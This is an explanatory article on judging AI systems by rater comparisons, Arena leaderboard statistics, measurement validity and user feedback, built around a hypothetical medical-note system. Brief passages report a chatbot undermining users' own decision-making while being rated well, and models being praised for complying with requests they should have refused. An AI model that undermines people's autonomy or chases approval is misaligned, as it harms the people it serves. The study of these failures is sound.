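# Judging AI systems by rater preferences and by the reports of users and affected people

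## Who can be asked to judge an AI system, and what can each of them know?

Developers, regulators and buyers can evaluate an AI system by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They can also use an outcome measure, a record of something that happened, such as the minutes a task took or a change in a patient's health. Or they can ask people, mainly in two ways. In a pairwise preference judgement, someone sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better, though some evaluations allow a tie. In an experience report, someone who has dealt with a working system says what it did and how it affected them.

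Three overlapping groups of people can judge an AI system. A rater judges outputs because an evaluator asked them to, usually without living with the consequences of using those outputs. A user works with a deployed system for their own purposes. An affected person is anyone whose life or work the system affects, including people who never use it and may not know it exists. Evaluators mostly ask raters to compare outputs, and ask users and affected people what happened, but a chatbot's developer can also show a user two answers during real work and ask them to choose one. Both the choice of whom to ask and the choice of what to ask limit what the answers can be evidence of.

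### Where the two requests come from

Preference judgements became important in AI as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that reward down. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaces the written reward with the judgements of a human overseer, who compares two short segments of behaviour, each a sequence of observations and actions, and picks the one they prefer. If some hidden reward function generated those picks, a well-trained program should score highly on it.

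Language-model developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fine-tune a model on selected examples and have raters compare its outputs. They use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single preference score, and then tune the language model so that its responses score higher. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the data available for analysis typically consist of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. So an analyst usually cannot tell what the rater knew, or what a real user would have done with the answer. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry can also use the same kind of data to rank finished models, by turning many choices into one score per system.

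Experience reports draw on several older practices. Companies have long collected complaints and reviews. Airlines and hospitals ask staff to report errors and near misses to help prevent more of them. Participatory design involves end users and affected communities in making a technology, and it contributed the idea that they should help decide what counts as a problem. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes "participatory AI" as the application of participatory design to AI development. All three practices are usually meant to repair or improve one thing, whereas a preference judgement chooses between two. Reports are also easier to collect than to use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that many organisations lack the skills to use user reviews and records of redress in product work. One way to address this difficulty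 is aggregated individual reporting, a standing arrangement that pools reports about one deployed system so that people can act on them.

### One system and three points of view

A hypothetical AI system records medical visits and drafts notes for the doctor to correct and sign. During one visit, a patient mentions that she stopped taking a blood-pressure tablet in March because it made her dizzy. The draft lists the tablet among her current medicines. The doctor is running late and signs the note without correcting the error.

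The developer hires a rater to compare notes of the same visit written by the old and new versions of the system. The rater sees both notes, whereas the doctor and patient normally see only one. She can judge which is clearer, better organised and free of contradictions, and she can get through fifty pairs in an afternoon. She can catch the false line about the tablet if the evaluator gives her the transcript and time to read it. Without the transcript, the false line looks as good as a true one, and perhaps better, because a full list of medicines looks thorough. Either way, she doesn't learn what happened after the doctor signed the note.

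The doctor can report on a month of use. She was in the room for every visit, and she knows which kinds of conversation come out garbled, roughly how much correcting she does, and whether she gets home earlier. She cannot describe the errors that remain in the records, because she corrected the ones she noticed. She also cannot compare the month with the same month without the system, only with her memory of earlier months.

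The patient knows what she said and which tablets she takes. When she opens her record weeks later, she can spot the false line, and she may be the first to learn of a consequence, such as a repeat prescription for the drug that made her dizzy. But she can't tell whether the software or the doctor introduced the mistake, and she may not know that software wrote the note. If she never opens the record, the error can still affect her, but she won't know to report it.

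Raters, doctors and patients encounter very different numbers of a system's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 notes in 100 misstate a medicine. A rater who reads 50 notes encounters one such error on average. A doctor with 300 visits a month signs or corrects about six. A patient with two visits a year would wait an average of 25 years for her first. Her account may be the best evidence anyone has about her own note, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often the system fails. Pooling many patients' accounts could reveal a pattern that no single patient could see.

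Designers had terms for these positions well before language models. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning call people who interact with a system or its output direct stakeholders, and everyone else affected by its use indirect stakeholders. In one of their examples, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but gave too little regard to the privacy of the patients whom the records describe.

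Because of the words "or its output", a nurse who reads the signed note is a direct stakeholder even if she has never opened the software, and the patient becomes one when she reads her record. *Electronic Health Records Are More Than a Work Tool* (2019), about a Swedish service that lets patients read their own records, reverses the labels, treating patients as direct stakeholders and physicians as indirect ones. So "direct" describes a person's relation to a particular system, and one person can have several relations at once.

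It is harder to decide where the group of affected people ends. Ajmani and colleagues are concerned with "secondary" stakeholders, who affect AI systems and are affected by them without having a direct contract with one. An example is a person whose recorded speech helped train the note-writing system. Taken far enough, this reasoning makes everyone a stakeholder in everything. As a rule of thumb for indirect stakeholders, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

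### Why "human feedback" is not one quantity

These answers are different kinds of statements, though AI developers often file them all under "human feedback". "Note A is better" is an evaluation. "It saves me an hour a day" is a claim about a duration, which the software's log might show to be false. "I never said that" is a claim about a past event, which the recording could settle. Each can be wrong in a different way, and an average of the three would be meaningless.

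The trouble persists inside a pile of answers that all look alike. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three things that RLHF takes for granted: that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that combining people who disagree recovers the true signal. They concentrate on the first two and distinguish four kinds of answer:

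- A *non-attitude* comes from someone with no view who answers because the form requires an answer.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may shift with the context.
- A *measurement artefact* reflects a fault in the instrument, for instance the order in which the two notes appear.
- A *genuine preference* tends to hold steady over time and under rewording, and to predict what the person actually chooses.

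Raters' choices lie on a continuum of signal strength more than in separate categories. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, probably rest on stable preferences. They also accept that variability can carry information, since a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. They object to treating that rater the same as one who has no view at all.

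Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. When told to choose the more "helpful" response, they may take the word to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. In the notes example, one rater wants every symptom recorded and another wants something a colleague can read in thirty seconds. Repeating the question won't reveal that they interpret it differently, since each may give the same answer every time. The remedy is a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values might call for different notes for different doctors.

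Two other papers challenge the idea of a single target. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats each answer as a "preference event", a judgement that depends on the prompt, the response and the evaluator's cultural, historical, linguistic and normative frame. In its example, two different years are acceptable answers to the same question, depending on the frame, so picking a single winner discards an acceptable answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* questions the assumption that labels reflect a fixed probability of preferring one response and that disagreement is just noise. It considers shifts in the rater's own state as an alternative explanation.

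All of this also applies to people who report their own experience. A doctor with no particular opinion will still tick a box when asked "How satisfied are you overall?" The advantage of an experience report is in the parts that describe events, because somebody can check those.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured things nobody can observe directly, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts their methods to AI. Its framework has four levels. The first is a loose background concept, such as "a good medical note". The second is an explicit definition, called the systematized concept, such as a note with no statements that the conversation doesn't support and no omissions that would change treatment. The third is the instruments that apply the definition, such as instructions for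 raters, a questionnaire, and a rule for combining answers. The fourth is the measurements themselves.

The levels should be kept apart because arguments about the definition and arguments about the instrument need different people. A patient may have nothing to add about scoring rules but a lot to say about whether a note that calls her "non-compliant" can be a good one. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often appear to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, and the definition then stays hidden in the instrument, where only specialists can dispute it.

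Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that someone gives to a measurement, so the same set of answers can be valid for a modest claim and invalid for an ambitious one. The claim "raters shown two notes usually choose version B" stays close to the data, "version B writes more accurate notes" goes further, and "version B is safer for patients" goes further still. The governing rule in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is that the wider the gap between what the evaluator measured and what the claim is about, the stronger the evidence must be.

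The table applies the main checks to both kinds of answer in the notes example.

| Property | What it asks | Test for rater comparisons | Test for experience reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the result repeat? | Show the same pair of notes again two weeks later and count the reversals; give one pair to ten raters and see how far they agree | Ask the doctor about the same month twice, a week apart |
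| Content validity | Does the measurement cover what matters in the concept, and only that? | Have doctors, nurses and patients list what makes a note good, then check the raters' instructions against the list | Check whether the form has any place for a false statement, or only for speed and ease of use |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with an established measure of the same concept? | Compare the choices with a specialist's count of errors against the recording | Compare the errors patients report with the same specialist's count |
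| Predictive validity | Does it predict something related that lies outside the measurement? | See whether doctors spend less time correcting the version that raters preferred | See whether doctors who report trouble later stop using the system |
| External validity | Does the result hold in other settings? | Repeat the comparison on visits with an interpreter | Repeat the survey at a clinic that did not volunteer for the trial |
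| Consequential validity | What follows from using the measurement? | After the developer tunes for raters' choices, check whether notes have grown too long to read | After managers start reading the reports, check whether doctors have stopped admitting mistakes |

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that a sound instrument can fail a reliability test if the thing it measures changes between measurements. If the developer updates the note-writing software mid-month, a doctor who gives a different answer in week four may be describing the updated version.

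*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of a person's height, writing each measurement as the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h, so random error averages out with more data. Systematic error does not. Ten thousand raters without the transcript will all accept the false tablet, and adding ten thousand more would not correct the error, even though their agreement would be excellent.

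Convergent validity, or agreement with another measure, is only as good as that other measure. Chehbouni and colleagues raise this problem with using language models to grade outputs. Researchers defend the practice by showing that the models' grades correlate with human judgements, but the criteria and instructions behind those judgements vary from study to study. In the notes example, two groups of raters who both lack the transcript would confirm each other's judgements, even though neither group could check the notes against it. It also helps to check discriminant validity, meaning whether a measurement is picking up something it shouldn't. If raters' choices track the length of the note and hardly anything else, they are a poor measure of accuracy.

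Researchers classify types of validity differently. Salaudeen and colleagues place predictive validity under "criterion" validity and convergent validity under "construct" validity. Wallach and colleagues use seven lenses, none called external validity, and address generalisation by asking which population the data came from. More importantly, these authors agree that no checklist can fully establish validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to re-examine it whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

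### Coverage of people, situations and failures

An evaluation can measure the data it collects well and still miss most of what matters. Coverage is the share of relevant people, situations and kinds of failure that an evaluation can capture, and it can be high for one of these and low for another.

Coverage of people refers to which people have a way to answer. For the notes system, the relevant people include doctors, nurses who read the notes, patients, and relatives who manage a patient's care. A survey inside the software reaches only the doctors. A form in the patients' online record reaches patients who log in and can read its language.

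Coverage of situations means which visits the answers are about. Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the population first (all possible outputs, those from typical use, or those from people trying to break the system) and then a design for sampling from it. A random sample of last month's visits represents ordinary use reasonably well if next month is similar, but it may contain hardly any visits in which a parent speaks for a child. A representative sample is harder to get before deployment. Old conversations with another system are a doubtful substitute, because what people type or say depends on that system's previous answers. This is less of a problem for note-writing software, since the patient is talking to the doctor, though doctors may speak differently once they know how the software handles their words.

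People can report a failure only if they can notice it. Raters can notice that a note is unreadable, but they need the transcript to notice an invented symptom. A patient can notice the invented symptom but probably not a wrong billing code. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of its use. Comparing two notes can reveal only first-order effects. Experience reports can also reveal second-order effects, but only as far as people can trace what happened to them back to the system. Suppose doctors who no longer write their own notes gradually remember less about their patients. Raters would not see this in a pair of notes, patients could not attribute it to the software, and the doctors themselves might well report that everything was fine.

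## How do pairwise judgements become a ranking, and what does the ranking mean?

The most heavily studied ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported that visitors had cast more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models. The site has released large samples of those votes, so outsiders have been able to check how reliable the ranking is.

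### From a vote to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a website ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or pressing "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It pools the votes, fits a score for each model and sorts the models by score.

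A visitor who brings a real question is partly a user, since she can act on the answer. But the site doesn't record what happens afterwards, so her vote is still a judgement of two texts, like a rater's.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often than an equally good one that meets strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each AI model i a score θᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the gap between their scores:

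P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A program then searches for the scores under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable.

Suppose voters compare two models, A and B, 100 times and choose A 60 times and B 40 times. The odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. With only these two models, the best-fitting gap equals this log-odds, and putting 0.41 into the formula gives back 60%. Leaderboards usually convert the gap to a scale based on chess's Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. A lead of 200 points would mean winning about 76% of the time.

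With only 100 votes, much of that 70-point lead could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 140 points. With 10,000 votes split the same way, the interval would run from about 63 to 77.

The original formula does not account for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, explain that Chatbot Arena counts each win twice, and each tie once as a win and once as a loss.

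The fitted scores also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A should beat C about 69% of the time. Real votes may not match this prediction. Suppose A and C are also compared 100 times and split the votes evenly, perhaps because C is better at the kind of question those visitors asked. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise. A's lead over B shrinks from 70 points to about 23, which implies a 53% win rate, although voters preferred A to B 60% of the time.

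### What a 70-point lead leaves out

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. The site therefore has to fix one model's score at an arbitrary value. Huang and colleagues report that it set Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, to 1,114. A score of 1,400 means that a model tends to beat those with lower scores, but the model could still be bad if the others are worse.

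Voters can press "both are bad" when they dislike both answers, but the ranking loses most of that information. In Chen and colleagues' ratings, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, as an ordinary tie does. If 1,000 people compare two systems, and 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B and 900 reject both, A ends up with 510 wins to B's 490 and a lead of about 7 points. A would have the same lead if the 900 had found both answers excellent and voted for a tie.

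The score also doesn't show how serious a system's faults were in the comparisons it lost. In the medical-notes example, suppose raters prefer the new version's note for 60 visits out of 100. Its other 40 notes might have been slightly wordy, or each might have left out a drug allergy. The gap is 0.41 in both cases, because a vote records only which note won, not the margin or the reason.

### Why evaluators compare answers anyway

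Hiding the models' names prevents well-known brands from winning votes on reputation, at least as long as voters can't recognise a model's style.

Comparing is also easier to do consistently than grading. A person needs a standard to give an answer 7 out of 10, and that standard may drift or differ from the next person's, whereas choosing between two answers on the same screen does not require one. Chen and colleagues draw on a long line of psychological research that found comparisons less sensitive to context than absolute ratings.

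Finally, the method takes little work to run, because visitors supply both the judgements and the questions, which can be new every day. Nobody has to write an answer key, so the evaluation can include requests for a poem or a travel plan. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the site at length but credits it with filling a gap left by multiple-choice tests, which no longer reflected the open-ended ways people used the models.

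### Voters' standards rose while the order held

If comparisons don't depend on a fixed standard, two models should stay in the same order when people's expectations change. Chen and colleagues could test this because many models on the site were fixed versions that never changed. They tracked how the votes on each pair of these models changed over time, using 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

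Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But in 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year.

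Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple rule. A voter comparing two answers has a threshold for acceptable quality. She rejects both if neither meets it, and otherwise picks the better one. As the threshold rises, she rejects more pairs, but she can still tell which answer is better. The rule doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because a higher threshold also changes which comparisons produce a winner.

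There are other possible explanations, and the data count against several of them:

- *Different voters.* The rise also appears within the same voter over time, at 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were stricter too: the later they arrived, the more likely they were to reject both answers on their first recorded vote.
- *Harder questions.* On easy English prompts with a single exchange, the rise was still 1.30 points a month.
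- *Hidden changes to the models.* For pairs of dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to keep fixed, it was 1.41 points a month.

The case is strong, though it has gaps. The log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't compare votes on identical questions. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also can't tell whether voters wanted more or had become better at spotting flaws. The evidence for a steady order comes mainly from 2024. In 2023, with few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points. A flat average could also hide rises in some pairs and falls in others.

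The average model on the site improved by 245 points over the period, enough to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. But the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A developer who measured satisfaction only by that share would have concluded that nothing had improved, and one who tracked it for an unchanged model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

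Evaluators can correct for this by keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking raters at every comparison which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

### First place can depend on two votes

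A ranking whose order is stable on average can still change at the top when a few votes are removed. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two (about 0.003%) swapped first and second place, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

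Both votes that decided first place were surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, the second-place model, against the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes carry extra weight because each vote affects a score in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. If the fit gives a strong model a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score about nineteen times as much as a win. A single vote that reflects unusual taste or a wrong button press can therefore matter more than a dozen expected votes.

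This is a worst-case test. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models here were nearly tied, and a wider gap would have been harder to overturn, so the result is best read as showing that the data didn't support a claim about which of the two was better. Rankings outside AI can also be sensitive in this way. In a dataset of 109,892 basketball results, removing 17 was enough to change the top team.

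Confidence intervals only partly solve the problem. LMArena also publishes ranks based on these intervals, which allow models to share a place. Huang and colleagues found cases in which one model led these ranks alone, but no longer held first place alone once they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

The top-ranked model was much harder to change on MT-bench, an evaluation with 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. It took 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the experts probably explain the difference. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them may be part of the reason.

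### The opponents and the questions matter too

A model's position depends partly on which other models are in the pool. In the three-model example, A's lead over B fell from 70 points to 23 when C was added, although no votes between A and B had changed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a link between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards a candidate for every rival ranked below it. Under this rule, adding a third candidate can reverse the order of the first two. The paper also shows that people acting in bad faith can shift these rankings substantially, so open platforms have to defend against manipulation.

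The mix of prompts matters at least as much. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 LMArena votes from April to July 2025, sorted the prompts by topic and ranked the models again within each topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. Rankings for some topics, such as home maintenance, nearly matched the overall ranking, with a correlation above 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that topic. Another model, minimax-m1, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

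So "best" here means best for the questions that this site's visitors asked. A hospital choosing software to analyse spreadsheets would learn more from the votes on similar tasks, if there are enough of them.

Mathematics questions can also be used to check whether voters prefer correct answers. Jung and colleagues used two language models to mark the answers and kept only the 2,143 comparisons on which the models agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so something other than correctness, such as the style of the explanation, was probably influencing them.

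### Private tests and unequal exposure

Developers can influence a ranking by choosing which model to enter. Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in battles they collected from January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer that tests many variants can release the one with the highest score, and the public never sees the others.

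Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result, even when the variants are identical, because each score contains random error. If β̂₁, …, β̂_N are the measured scores of N variants, the best score has a higher expected value than any one score chosen in advance: E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

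Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but the criticism depends on this noise, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from it.

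The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. Those figures can't both come from the same assumptions, since more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena says the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

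A rough calculation supports LMArena if the variants are identical. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high before any new votes came in.

But developers rarely test identical variants. If the variants differ, the winner may please Arena's voters more than the others do, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena sees nothing wrong with this, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will choose models that suit this site, and that only a few developers knew they could test so many variants. LMArena answers that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that every developer may submit variants, as far as capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since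 LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

The Llama 4 release shows why the concern about fit is reasonable. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human preferences and should have made this clearer. The platform then added the version that Meta had released for download. A reader who chose Llama 4 because of the original score would have downloaded a different model from the one that received it.

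Models also differ in how often visitors see them. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. More battles make a model's score more precise and can give its developer more visitor prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

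LMArena disputes Singh and colleagues' count of open models. It puts the share of open models at 40.9% and says the critique put it at 8.8%. Much of the difference comes from the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and together these make 38.6%.

To find out whether the extra data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts drawn from the site, and, as LMArena points out, a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but not how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

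Models leaving the site can also make the ranking less reliable. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model's score is based on old questions and opponents. If too many models disappear, there may be too few comparisons linking old models to new ones to place them reliably on one scale.

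The platform has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena has listed retired models publicly since June 2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) added that a score based on pre-release votes stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. That September, the site still showed high-scoring models, and models with uncertain scores, more often than others. It reweighted the votes to keep this from biasing the scores, but reweighting does not change who receives the data. By April 2026, Arena (2026) described a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform, with adjustments".

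Developers may still test several private variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the platform shares the results privately with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked the platform to publish every score permanently, including scores for variants that a developer decides not to release, but it has not adopted that rule.

### Is there a stable preference to measure?

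Better sampling and stricter rules can help only if the votes reflect a preference. The Arena data include over 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies are usually almost the same, and voters could choose a tie, but Jung and colleagues found that voters declared a winner 79% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers that people give without having a view. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In one case, a person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences that the person had constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent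 cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also relied on content. The researchers counted an unstable rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people so little to have a preference about.

Wording affected ratings even when the subject was serious. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

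These inconsistencies may not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, removing inconsistent raters may change the result as well as reduce the noise.

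Ghafouri and colleagues studied numerical ratings, but a person who rates inconsistently might still choose the same answer every time in a direct comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a small test of this. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer using personal information about the participant and the other not. Because the questions were their own, these participants should be more likely than most raters to have real preferences.

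Ten of the raters came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called the answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

Strong preferences plausibly last longer than slight ones, but ten people are too few to establish it. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and about 41% to 75% for slight ones, so they overlap widely. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from "slightly better" to that answer counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so the 58.6% repeat rate does not mean that slight preferences were close to coin flips. The researchers still thought the slight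 preferences too unreliable for testing their models and used only the strong ones.

How unstable votes affect a ranking depends on why they are unstable. If 30% of voters choose at random and the rest favour A over B by 60 to 40, A wins 57% of the time and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to about 49. A still ranks above B, and more votes can make up for the lost precision. If the uncertain voters instead lean towards whichever answer is longer or better formatted, the error is systematic and the order can change.

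Two very different populations can produce the same 60% preference for A over B, and so the same 70-point lead on the Elo scale, even when the preference is measured perfectly. In one, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, so a developer could satisfy nearly everyone by offering both. In the other, every person prefers A six times out of ten, depending on mood, context or wording, and offering both would help much less. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to ask the same people about the same answers again.

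## How do users and affected people report what happened to them?

A voter on a comparison site is finished once she has chosen an answer. To find out whether the answer was useful, an evaluator has to hear from the person who used it or from someone affected by the result. Evaluators can do this in six main ways, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

| Method | Who can speak | About what | When | What the evaluator gets |
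|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | Anyone using the product | One answer | Straight away | Approval or disapproval, sometimes with a comment |
| The user's next message | Anyone who continues the conversation | Usually the previous answer | Straight away | A complaint, correction or thanks, which someone has to interpret |
| Survey | People the evaluator invites | Weeks or months of use | After a period of use | Ticked boxes and short written answers |
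| Interview | People who agree to talk | Whatever the conversation covers | Once, or at intervals | A transcript, including answers to follow-up questions |
| Browser extension | Members of a community who install it | One conversation | When the user decides to report it | The user's purpose, the result and the full conversation |
| Standing report system | Anyone its operator admits, which can include non-users | One event or a series of events | At any time | Reports that the operator can analyse together |

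Feedback buttons and chat logs collect reports only from people who use the system. An evaluator can survey or interview people who never use it, but has to find them first.

### Clicks and follow-up messages

A thumbs button takes one click, and some products add a box for comments. The click shows whether the user liked the answer at that moment. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) point out in *MonitrLLM* that it doesn't show what the user was trying to do, whether the answer worked in their situation, or how much effort it took to get. A doctor could give a tidy draft note a thumbs-up and learn that it lists the wrong tablet only when a pharmacist calls.

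People can also feel differently about a conversation later. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and found rare cases in which the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected initially rated those conversations positively.

Users who never click a feedback button may still show what they think of a response in their next message. If someone requests a graph and then asks for a label on one axis, the first graph probably lacked something they wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such signs in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people often go to test models. WildChat, collected from users of a free chatbot who agreed to share their conversations, is closer to everyday use.

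The researchers classified each message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of dissatisfaction:

- The user rephrases the request.
- The user says that the answer is wrong.
- The user says that it is wrong and explains how to correct it.
- The user asks for something that the answer left out.

Researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. Praise was rare. Pairs of researchers labelling the same conversations agreed fairly well when distinguishing praise, dissatisfaction and no feedback, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.74.

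A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so Liu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini. On full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback did contain feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that contained it. Their larger analyses depend on these labels.

In those analyses, praise was a poor guide to quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS they were also less well written, though in WildChat praise tended to follow the best-written prompts. The researchers read through the prompts and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training a model to repeat every praised answer would therefore reinforce those answers too.

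Complaints looked more promising because they often describe what to fix. Liu and colleagues took prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and used GPT-4o-mini to write two sets of new answers. For one set they gave it only the original prompt, and for the other they added the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on each set.

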